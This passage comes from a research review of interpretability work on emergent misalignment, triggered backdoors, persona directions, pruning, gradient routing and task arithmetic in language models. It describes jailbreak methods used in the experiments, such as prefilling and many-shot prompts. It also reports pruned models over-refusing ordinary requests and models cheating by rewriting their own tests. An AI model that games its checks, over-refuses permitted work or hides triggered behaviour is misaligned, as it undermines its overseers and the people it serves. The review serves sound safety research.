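*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each misaligned model was compared with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the topic alone. In all four, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal and for being an assistant fell.

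In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak-persona feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice never made more than 35% misaligned. Only about a fifth of the features the researchers picked by hand caused misalignment, but features drawn at random from the same lists almost never did.

However, the features that caused misalignment most strongly were not always effective at removing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair models across the different fields, although another Gemma 2 feature brought misalignment close to 1% in all of them. A feature can therefore produce misaligned answers even if fine-tuning did not use it, so steering a model that has not been fine-tuned is weak evidence about what happens inside a backdoored one.

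Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did. They suggest that either the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing explains the difference.

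The format seems more likely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that training on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum caused broad misalignment, and that the answers with the most downvotes caused more of it. But even the top-rated answers caused some, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model's earlier safety training.

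### Evidence that the persona comes first

The SAE studies chose their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead defined the representation in advance, using only the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations on its words reflects how the model represents the speaker.

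For each of four fields, including medicine and code, Nadaf reduced these differences to a subspace with four dimensions, out of 5,120 in the residual stream. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two of these subspaces, their overlap is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.0008 for random ones. The average across the four fields was 0.51, so the model represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way.

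Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace $U$ from its activations, replacing $h$ with $h - UU^\top h$ on every forward pass. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the untouched model raised misalignment from zero to 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers stayed coherent.

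Surprisingly, removing the same subspace from the weight gradients made no difference. This stopped training from changing the weights in ways that write directly along the persona, but misalignment was still 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream and $a$ its input. After training, the amount it writes along a persona direction $u$ is

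$$u\cdot(W+\Delta W)(a+\Delta a) = u\cdot Wa + u\cdot W\Delta a + u\cdot \Delta W(a+\Delta a)$$

The restriction makes the last term zero but leaves $u\cdot W\Delta a$. Changes in earlier layers can alter the input $a$ without writing along $u$, and the old weights $W$ then turn the altered input into more of the persona. This fits the idea that fine-tuning uses a persona the model already has. The two restrictions are not exactly comparable, however, because Nadaf trained seven kinds of weight matrix when removing the subspace from activations and only two when restricting the gradients.

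A more serious problem is that, with the persona subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Its score for reproducing that advice was 0.90 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00 with the subspace removed. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the ability to play any bad character, so the result can't show that broad misalignment is separate from giving bad advice in one field.

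The subspace also mattered less after training. Removing it from a misaligned model while it generated answers reduced misalignment by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may come from other representations, which would mean the persona is needed for the behaviour to form but isn't the only thing producing it afterwards. This form of removal may also be weaker.

Nadaf offers further, much weaker evidence that the persona comes first. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. A step on harmless chat pushed it further still, so most of the push is unrelated to malicious intent.

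### The training method can change the answer

Nadaf trained low-rank adapters, as did Vetter and colleagues. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that choosing between an adapter and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, can determine whether a model becomes broadly misaligned. They trained Qwen2.5-32B both ways on identical data, using a rank-32 adapter. The table gives the misalignment rates for the version that was already instruction-tuned.

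| Training data | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The difference for insecure code also showed up in the weights. Drake and Eberstadt defined a persona direction as the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. The adapter's weight changes lay along this direction 3.7 times as much as random changes would. For full fine-tuning, the ratio was 1.4, about the same as for secure code.

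Their explanation is that the persona is a shortcut. An adapter has limited capacity, so it can fit insecure code most easily by strengthening a character that would write such code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a dedicated circuit for the task. To test this, they measured how the training loss changes when one pushes the activations towards the persona. In the original model, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code and close to zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, it was about −0.004, so the persona no longer helped.

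But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so much of the benefit in the original model had little to do with the code being insecure. Better support comes from checkpoints during full fine-tuning, where misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, so the model did not adopt the persona early and drop it later.

If this account is right, conditional training on the same data could produce different internals depending on the fine-tuning method. A model with an adapter might activate a shared persona when the trigger appears, while a fully fine-tuned model might build something closer to a separate module. None of these experiments included a trigger, so they don't test this prediction. Evidence from adapters may therefore overstate how often hidden behaviours rely on shared personas.

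The contrast may also be specific to this model. One of the five adapter runs on insecure code showed no more misalignment than its control, and adapters on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 produced little misalignment at any rank. In the 32B model, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank adapters had more capacity, but they also fitted the training data more closely, and Drake and Eberstadt don't claim to have separated the two causes.

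Bad medical advice produced misalignment under both methods. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model's representations of such advice and of general misbehaviour are already close, so fitting the advice leads to general misbehaviour however much capacity is available. They tried to prevent this by subtracting the persona direction from the activations during full fine-tuning, but this raised misalignment from 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Subtracting random directions did not raise it.

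The two interventions reward different changes to the weights, which could explain why this result looks like the opposite of Nadaf's. Suppose the training data favours a persona strength of 1, and the researchers subtract 2 throughout training. The weights can compensate by learning to produce 3, so the strength is 3 once the subtraction stops. Projecting the persona out holds its strength at zero whatever the weights do, so training doesn't reward producing more of it.

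### How many misaligned directions are there?

A single shared persona would be more convincing if models trained on different data ended up with the same misaligned direction. Soligo and colleagues reported this for models trained on several kinds of bad advice, whose directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* repeats the comparison with data in other formats, including some advice rewritten as code with the same content. For example, a model that had learned to profess a love of out-of-tune recorder solos now completed a function that returns the same statement.

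| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Changing the format therefore changed the direction more than changing the topic did. An ablation on the Olmo medical model confirmed that the difference matters. Removing the model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

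This is the best evidence for separate representations, and it is especially relevant because many accidental triggers are formats, such as a code template. But the comparison is between different models, not between two contexts in one model. The directions may also include more than misalignment, because any difference between a model's misaligned and aligned answers, including style, contributes to the average.

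Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions for different contexts are mostly separate but share a small part. They used a stricter measure of similarity that gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. On this measure, the directions for insecure code and medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs among code, medical, financial and sports advice were between 0.03 and 0.12. Two estimates of the code direction from separate training runs had a similarity of about 0.8, so noise can't account for the low figures. The shared part was of little use for ablation. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 21% to 10%, but removing the code direction had no effect.

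They also built an evil persona vector from the original model alone. Adding it caused misalignment in all three models they tried, but removing it from the medical model did not reduce that model's misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found the same asymmetry with SAE features. A model seems to have several directions that can each produce misaligned answers, and fine-tuning relies on some of them more than others.

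Nadaf's shared subspace can be reconciled with these results. Nadaf measured how the original model represents a speaker described as reckless in the prompt, and found similar representations for code and advice. The other two studies measured what fine-tuning changed, and those changes could differ between code and advice even if both start from the same representation of a reckless speaker.

A narrowly misaligned model gives bad answers in one field but behaves well elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, which found that narrow and broad misalignment correspond to distinct linear representations, and that fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default. Zhang and colleagues indirectly support the finding about the default. They varied the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice, and found no run that had much less broad misalignment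 while fitting the data equally well.

Dubiński and colleagues take the distinction as support for their view that the conditional and unconditional parts of misalignment are separable, so that a fix can suppress one and leave the other. But conditional misalignment is only partly analogous to narrow misalignment. A conditionally misaligned model misbehaves on all kinds of tasks once it sees its cue, while a narrowly misaligned model misbehaves on only one kind. The conditionally misaligned model could well use the same representation as a broadly misaligned one and differ only in when that representation is active.

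### Which direction is active when the cue appears?

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 500 malicious answers to prompts with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 good answers to the same questions without it. The models expressed the malicious character strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all when it was absent.

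They then measured how far Qwen's activations moved along an evil persona vector. Activations along the vector stayed near their normal level without the trigger but rose sharply with it, and higher values went with more evil answers. Activations along the same vector also rose in a model trained to be evil without a trigger, when a jailbreak written to suit its character succeeded. In the equation, the triggered model seems to have $c$ near zero and a large $k$, which favours a shared persona with a gate.

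There are several reasons for caution. Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's response, and a model in the middle of writing something evil will probably register as evil whatever caused it to start. The training data also made a match likely, because another model wrote the malicious answers under instructions to be evil, and researchers use similar instructions to construct such a vector. A model that picks up a coding trigger by accident might not use the same direction. Su and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since they didn't remove the vector to see whether the trigger still worked.

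In their experiments on inoculation prompting, Kwon and colleagues avoided the timing problem by measuring similarity to the training examples before the model had written anything. This similarity also predicted misalignment in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a rank correlation of 0.77, versus 0.51 for similarity between the prompts' texts.

The best layer for predicting misalignment was layer 16 of 28 in the smaller model and layer 32 of 48 in the larger one. The best layer for predicting writing in capital letters was close to the output in both models. Kwon and colleagues see this difference as a sign that misalignment works more like a persona than a formatting habit. The SAE studies also found their persona features in the middle layers.

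However, similarity between whole activation vectors doesn't isolate a persona. A prompt's activations could be close to those of the training examples because the prompt evokes the same character, or because the network detects a similar context and then uses some other representation to produce the behaviour. We may therefore be able to predict $g(x)$ very well from this similarity and still learn little about which direction the gate controls.

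*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* makes a related argument that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. In the fine-tuned models, misalignment tended to fall with distance from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. When an evil system prompt made the original models behave badly instead, the correlation averaged only −0.08.

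This difference in correlation is good evidence against a persona that fine-tuning switches on equally in every context. It is much weaker evidence against a gated persona, which fine-tuning brings out mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. A system prompt can bring out the same persona in every context, and that would produce the same difference in correlation.

Zhang and colleagues found a pattern that fits a graded gate. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on test prompts in much the same directions as those on training prompts. At the end of the prompt, the more similar a test prompt's activations were to those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar their shifts were. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the model's answers were afterward. The rest presumably depends partly on the training data, since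 different datasets misalign the same model on different questions.

Distance from the training data also does little to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* added a few random tokens to the end of a question. This often changed the score for evil answers greatly, but the change in distance predicted almost none of the change in score. The standard persona direction for misalignment predicted it well in one model and not at all in another. The paper also fitted a direction to predict misalignment from the original model's activations, which did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. The original model's activations therefore contain information about where misalignment will appear that neither a single distance nor the standard persona direction captures.

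It is difficult to test whether a model uses the same direction with and without its cue if it is misaligned only when the cue is present, because there are no misaligned answers from the ordinary context from which to estimate a direction. A model that is misaligned in both contexts, but more often in one, would be more useful. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code behaved this way, with more misaligned answers when prompts evoked coding, and an open model with similar behavior would suit the test. Researchers could estimate a direction from each context and remove it in the other. If the two contexts share a persona, removing either direction should reduce misalignment in both.

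## Can the weights behind one behaviour be cut out?

Removing a persona direction changes a model's activations but not its weights. The most direct test for a structural partition is to delete the weights that seem to produce one behaviour and check whether the model still shows the other. Deleting weights is called pruning, and engineers usually do it to make a network smaller.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned the weights that models use to comply with harmful requests. Nobody planted this behaviour, but it depends on context. Safety training is a form of conditional training, because it rewards models for refusing dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones. A jailbreak brings out the compliance that this training suppressed.

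### Choosing which weights to delete

Orgad and colleagues started with 412 harmful requests and had a jailbroken copy of each model answer them. The loss on each answer is $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})$, which is low when the model finds the answer likely. They then gave every weight $W$ a score, averaged over the examples:

$$I(W) = W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

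The gradient is the slope of the loss, so moving a weight from $W$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score $I(W)$ of −0.1, and deleting it raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.1. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

Many of these weights also help the model write ordinary English. To spare them, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and protected the top scorers. If $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ for harmful answers and $S_{\text{benign}}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ for harmless ones, they deleted the weights in

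$$S_{\text{harm}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%. Across the models, between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights were left to delete. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

### What the cut removes and what it spares

The researchers tested Llama and two Qwen2.5 models on new harmful requests, using a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and useful it is. Under a role-play jailbreak in ten languages, pruning lowered the scores of all three models by more than 99%. An optimised string of text raised the original Llama's score to 0.28, but the pruned version scored only 0.002 with the same string.

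Stronger attacks still partly worked after pruning. The strongest attack removed the weights behind refusal and used prefilling, which writes the opening words of a compliant answer for the model. Under this attack, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. When the prompt contained 256 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.43 to 0.24.

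The choice of weights mattered. Deleting random weights of similar sizes from the same parts of the network had almost no effect, and deleting the next-highest-scoring weights had less effect than deleting the top ones. Deleting weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even when requests that also involved those harms were left out. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially, but they hardly overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

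Pruning cannot separate every ability this cleanly. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to target factual knowledge, trivia accuracy and harmful answers declined together. Pruning can therefore remove harmful compliance without removing factual knowledge, but not the reverse. This pattern fits the *mixed* hypothesis better than separate modules, because harmful answers seem to depend on some weights of their own as well as the general weights that everything else uses.

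Orgad and colleagues report that pruning can selectively damage either harmful answers or refusals, but this is weaker evidence for separate weights than it seems. Their preferred method of pruning refusal deleted the weights with the most positive scores on harmful answers. Those weights are at the opposite end of the ranking from the ones deleted to remove harmful answers, so the two sets could not overlap. Refusing and complying are also alternative responses to the same request, so damage to a mechanism that chooses between them could cause the same pattern.

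However, a switch can't explain all the results. When the researchers pruned both sets of weights and prefilled the answer, the model often wrote repetitive nonsense, in one case a long string of the letter I, instead of refusing or complying. If pruning had only left a switch stuck on refusal, removing refusal should have brought the harmful answers back.

The two behaviours also differ in where their weights are. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as pruning them throughout the network. For harmful answers, the researchers had to prune weights in half of Llama's layers to match the full effect, and in the Qwen models even the best half was not enough. Refusal seems to be controlled at one depth, while the weights for harmful answers are few but spread across many layers.

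### What pruning damages by accident

The deleted weights are necessary for much of the harmful behaviour but not sufficient for it. Orgad and colleagues point out that a model that kept only these weights would produce nothing useful, because a harmful answer also depends on grammar, facts and reasoning.

Scores on most standard benchmarks changed little, with the largest drop in instruction following. But the pruned models became much more cautious about harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of them, but apologised first 73% of the time.

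The pruned Llama and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models kept much of their understanding of harm. They refused almost every request to explain why something was dangerous, but when given the first few words of an answer, they produced explanations that scored 4.2 and 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.6 and 5.0 before pruning. Pruning still impaired Llama's judgement, raising the share of harmless requests it called harmful from 2% to 32%.

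Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples brought back much of the behaviour, though some of the recovered answers lacked detail. When asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the pruned Llama gave a name and a one-line description, whereas the unpruned model explained how the tool would work. But the quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was never in the deleted weights, and that pruning mainly made it hard for the model to use that knowledge in an answer.

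### Safety training makes the weights easier to separate

Comparing models at different stages of training provides the strongest link between this work and conditional training. Pruning removed 92% of the harmfulness in the safety-trained Llama under prefilling, but only 48% in the pretrained-only version, with a loss of at most 5 percentage points in trivia accuracy. Developers of the open OLMo 3 models have also released checkpoints from each stage. The table shows how much harmfulness pruning could remove with a loss of at most 10 points.

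| Latest training stage | Removed under prefilling | Removed under prefilling, with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | – |
| Extra pretraining on selected data | 55% | – |
| Training on long texts | 78% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning works mainly by making the model refuse more, so most of the benefit disappears once refusal is disabled. After training on preferred and rejected answers, pruning impairs the harmful answers themselves. A ten-point allowance is generous for a model that gets only about 45% of the trivia questions right. But when the limit was five points, the last two stages still reached 83% and 73% with refusal disabled.

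Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the critical weights in a smaller, more separable set. If so, training a model to treat two kinds of request differently can create some separation between weights where there was little before. The comparison is not controlled, though, because later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind. The result also depends on model size. Pruning could separate harmful answers from general ability in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but not in one with 1.5 billion.

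Some evidence suggests that the content of the training matters as well as the amount. A Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training showed little separation once refusal was disabled. The pretrained Qwen models, which already refused some requests, showed a lot of separation under prefilling.

### Pruning before misalignment appears

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, Orgad and colleagues reversed the order and pruned the model before the harmful training. To choose which weights to prune, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples of bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice and had it answer 1,000 further questions. They used those answers to score the weights, then pruned the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. Finally, they fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

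The pruned models learned to give bad advice about as well as the unpruned ones, even on the questions used to choose the weights, but broad misalignment fell in every case. After training on bad medical advice, an unpruned model told a user who was fed up with her husband to steal from him, while the pruned model suggested couple's therapy. Pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment that another kind caused. Pruning random weights did not help, and pruning the weights for harmful compliance helped only occasionally.

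This separates broad from narrow misbehaviour more cleanly than Nadaf's experiment, which also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Broad misalignment seems to depend on some weights that narrow bad advice doesn't require. There were harmful side effects in some models, including a significant drop in one Qwen model's coding ability.

But the pruned models could still be conditionally misaligned. Orgad and colleagues used the eight standard questions, which can miss this kind of misalignment, and counted only answers unrelated to the training topic. The models still had their narrow bad habits, so a sentence about a patient or an investment might be enough to bring out broader ones. Adding such sentences to the eight questions would be an easy way to check.

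### Masks for planted backdoors

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looked for removable weights in models with an actual trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with several backdoors, then trained masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that mark each neuron as kept or removed. They count each output of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. One mask defines a large "clean" network that should behave normally even when the trigger is present, and the other defines a small circuit that should produce only the backdoor behaviour. The training penalises any neuron that appears in both.

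The table gives the attack success rates for Llama before and after deleting the neurons left out of the clean network.

| Trigger and behaviour | Neurons deleted | Before | After | After, on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented phrase, refuses the request | 0.42% | 100% | 0% | 0.4% |
| The letters "cf", gives a harmful answer | 0.13% | 91% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Poetic style, mislabels news | 0.14% | 100% | 15% | 30% |

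General knowledge scores fell by only 1.5 to 3.3 points. This is good evidence that a small cut can disable a fine-tuned backdoor when the researcher knows its trigger. Yu and colleagues' own overlap figures seem to contradict their stronger conclusion that the backdoor occupies a compact circuit separate from normal abilities.

For the refusal backdoor, the small circuit contains about 1.7% of Llama's neurons and is enough to produce the refusal on every triggered prompt. The neurons it shares with the clean network make up 1.70% of all neurons, so almost every neuron in the backdoor circuit is still in the model after the backdoor has stopped working, despite the penalty for overlap. The overlap is similar in Qwen, where the circuit contains about 6.8% of all neurons and the shared part contains 6.75%.

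Few of the neurons deleted from Llama can therefore belong to the circuit that was sufficient by itself. The clean network contains nearly all of that circuit but doesn't refuse, so something else in the network must be suppressing it. Deleting the 0.42% seems to have shifted the balance between competing parts of the network rather than removed a separate module.

These results pass only a naive version of the two-way damage test, because the two deletions differ greatly in size. Deleting 0.42% of the neurons removes the backdoor and spares normal behaviour, while deleting everything outside the small circuit, 98% of the neurons, removes normal behaviour and spares the backdoor. Losing that many neurons would ruin almost any complex ability, but a fixed refusal is simple enough for the remaining 2% to produce. A fair test would delete a similar number of neurons in both cases.

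The size of a mask is also a poor guide to the size of a mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, at the same level of performance, trained masks found much smaller circuits than ranking components by gradient scores. Yu and colleagues could also disable most of the refusal backdoor by deleting 3.6% of the attention heads instead of 0.42% of the neurons. When they left out a step that keeps the mask strictly on or off during training, attack success and the model's score on school mathematics problems both fell to zero, so the backdoor had stopped working only because the whole model had.

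### Personality subnetworks that are nearly identical

The word "subnetwork" suggests a part that one could lift out of the whole. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, use it for something much less distinct. They wanted to make a model act like a particular personality type, such as an introvert, without training it. They ran text in that style through the model and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the average strength of its input:

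$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\cdot \mathbb{E}\,|h_j|$$

The masks kept the highest-scoring weights in each row of a weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the main personality experiment on Llama 2 13B, each mask kept 40% of the weights. The masked models often shifted towards the intended type on a personality questionnaire, with success rates of 44% to 75% depending on the method and how many weights it kept.

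However, the masks for opposite personalities were nearly the same. Those for introversion and extraversion differed in 1.34% of their entries, and those for intuition and sensing in only 0.75%. If two masks each keep 40% of the weights and differ in 1.34% of entries, their intersection covers 39.33% of the network and their union 40.67%, so their Jaccard index is

$$\frac{0.3933}{0.4067}\approx 0.97$$

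By this measure, the introvert and extravert subnetworks are almost the same. The small difference between them may be enough to change the model's answers, but it is weak evidence that the model contains a separate part for each personality. A large shared network with a small adjustment fits these numbers at least as well.

Ye and colleagues also devised a contrastive version for opposed personas, such as seeking wealth and rejecting it. It chooses the weights for one persona first and then excludes them from the other persona's mask, so the procedure itself makes the masks disjoint. This improved accuracy at choosing wealth-seeking answers from 54.5% to 66.0% in Llama 2. Forcing the masks apart can therefore be useful, but the improvement does not show that the model keeps the two personas apart. For power-seeking answers, accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 54.0%, when guessing between two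 options would give 50%.

Ye and colleagues ran one causal test, in which they applied the mask for one personality type to Llama 3 and then restored the deleted weights in one matrix at a time. Restoring a matrix in an early MLP moved the balance between "thinking" and "feeling" answers from 3–17 to 9–11, closer to that of the unmasked model. This suggests that some deletions affect the answers more than others. But the experiment doesn't show whether those deletions affect only this personality, since restoring part of a heavily pruned network could change its answers for many reasons.

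Choosing a mask is a way of shaping a network. A mask for 13 billion weights involves 13 billion yes-or-no choices, so it can produce a behaviour that was not stored in any particular place in the unmasked network. Searches for masks therefore need a comparison with untrained networks, like the one Lepori and colleagues made.

Selective damage is less likely to happen by chance, because the rest of the network stays in place and can compensate. For the personality masks, a researcher could delete from the full model only the weights that the introvert mask keeps and the extravert mask drops, then do the reverse. If each deletion weakened only the corresponding personality, and random deletions of the same size weakened neither, that would be good evidence for separate parts.

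### Networks that researchers train to come apart

Language models can contain real modules. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that backdoors made by editing weights directly can be very local, but this is not evidence that ordinary training makes them local too. Training methods that separate behaviours on purpose are a better comparison. They act as a positive control because they show what pruning looks like when the modules exist.

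These methods use gradient routing, which controls which weights each training example may change. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several small modules $E_2,\dots,E_N$ to every MLP, beside a large core $E_1$. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Each $m_i$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When a training text belongs to a special subject, such as virology, training switches on that subject's module and always updates it, but updates the core only some of the time. Deleting the virology module later should remove the model's knowledge of virology without affecting the other subjects.

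Roland and colleagues score their model against an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. A small model trained on children's stories scored 0.99 on a subject whose module was switched on and 0.61 on one whose module was switched off. A model that had never seen stories on the missing subject scored 0.65 on it. The pattern held for all four modules, so the separation passes the damage test for each.

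A score of 0.61 also shows that much of an ability remains even when the module is real and the deletion is clean, because the core has learned grammar and storytelling from the rest of the training data. Behaviours in a language model will nearly always share such general skills, so it is more useful to ask how much of each behaviour is separate from them.

In models trained on real scientific text and code, restoring the removed subjects by fine-tuning was about as hard as teaching the model subjects it had never seen, and much harder than restoring subjects that unlearning methods had removed after training. By contrast, 30 examples restored much of the harmful behaviour that Orgad and colleagues had pruned. The tasks and amounts of training data differ, but we would expect this contrast if a routed module holds much of the knowledge while the pruned weights only help the model express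 it.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply routing to a behaviour instead of a subject in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model writes both a solution and the test that checks it. The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by using subtler tricks. A monitor catches only the crudest cheating.

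The researchers added two identical sets of neurons to the network, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. During training, answers that the monitor flagged as cheating updated only the forget adapter, and all other answers updated both. Training also included separate programming problems, on which only the retain adapter was active. With both adapters on, the trained model used the crude trick in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the forget adapter cut cheating of every kind to almost zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

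The negative control is the most useful result for judging ordinary fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues trained the same two adapters without routing, so that every answer updated both. After they deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of its answers. Providing a separate adapter was therefore not enough for training to confine the cheating to it.

The gap was even larger in a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, which learned from recorded attempts at programming tasks. When prompted to cheat, the routed model never did so after the deletion, while the unrouted one cheated on about 80% of tasks. This comparison is based on one training run per method and 99 test tasks. Without such a prompt, most methods produced little cheating and routing had no clear advantage.

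Neither control rules out a partition that forms by itself. The two adapters were identical, so without routing, cheating was no more likely to be learned in one than in the other. The behaviour could depend on a small set of weights scattered across both adapters, as the weights for harmful answers are scattered across layers. Deleting a whole adapter would not reveal such a set.

Routing can also fail. In two of six toy tasks, performance fell to near zero when the researchers left out the training steps that use the retain adapter alone. One likely reason is that useful skills had ended up in the forget adapter, so deleting it removed them too.

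It is unclear why routing works on cheating that the monitor misses, since those answers update both adapters. One explanation is that the forget adapter already contains features for cheating, so further examples mostly strengthen those. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found signs of this in pretraining, where unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject mainly changed the weights set aside for it. Ward and colleagues saw no strong difference of that kind in their toy tasks. A simpler explanation for the puzzle experiment is that the crude trick already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from discovering the others.

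Routed networks could also help to settle how far to trust pruning, because the location of their triggered behaviour is known. In an ordinary fine-tuned model, nobody knows in advance which weights produce that behaviour, so a researcher can't check whether a mask has found the right ones. If gradient scores or trained masks identified the forget adapter in a routed network, and identified nothing comparable in the same network trained without routing, a small mask in an ordinary backdoored model would be much better evidence of a module.

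## Can a hidden behaviour be added or subtracted as a change in weights?

Pruning sets weights to zero, whereas fine-tuning mostly nudges weights that were already doing something. To remove a fine-tuned behaviour, a researcher could therefore try to reverse the nudges and keep the rest of each weight. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced this approach in 2022. It works with task vectors, which a researcher can scale, add to a model or subtract from it. If $\theta_0$ is the list of original weights and $\theta_t^*$ the list after fine-tuning on task $t$, then

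$$\tau_t = \theta_t^* - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t$$

A positive coefficient $\alpha_t$ strengthens what the model learned from the task, and a negative one weakens it. All the models need the same architecture because the method matches weights one by one.

Suppose a model with two weights outputs $\theta \cdot x$ and starts at $\theta_0 = (5, 1)$. Fine-tuning on task A moves the weights to $(6, 2)$, a change of $\tau_A = (1, 1)$. Fine-tuning the original model on task B instead moves them to $(8, -2)$, a change of $\tau_B = (3, -3)$. Adding both changes to $\theta_0$ gives $(9, -1)$. Inputs for task A look like $(1, 1)$, and inputs for task B look like $(1, -1)$.

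| Input | Original model | With $\tau_A$ | With $\tau_B$ | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, $(1, 1)$ | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Task B, $(1, -1)$ | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Each task vector changes both weights but affects only its own task. Subtracting $\tau_B$ from the combined model returns task B to 4 and leaves task A at 8. Pruning could not do this, since setting either weight to zero would change both outputs.

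### Separating tasks by their inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named this property weight disentanglement. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. A network $f$ is disentangled if

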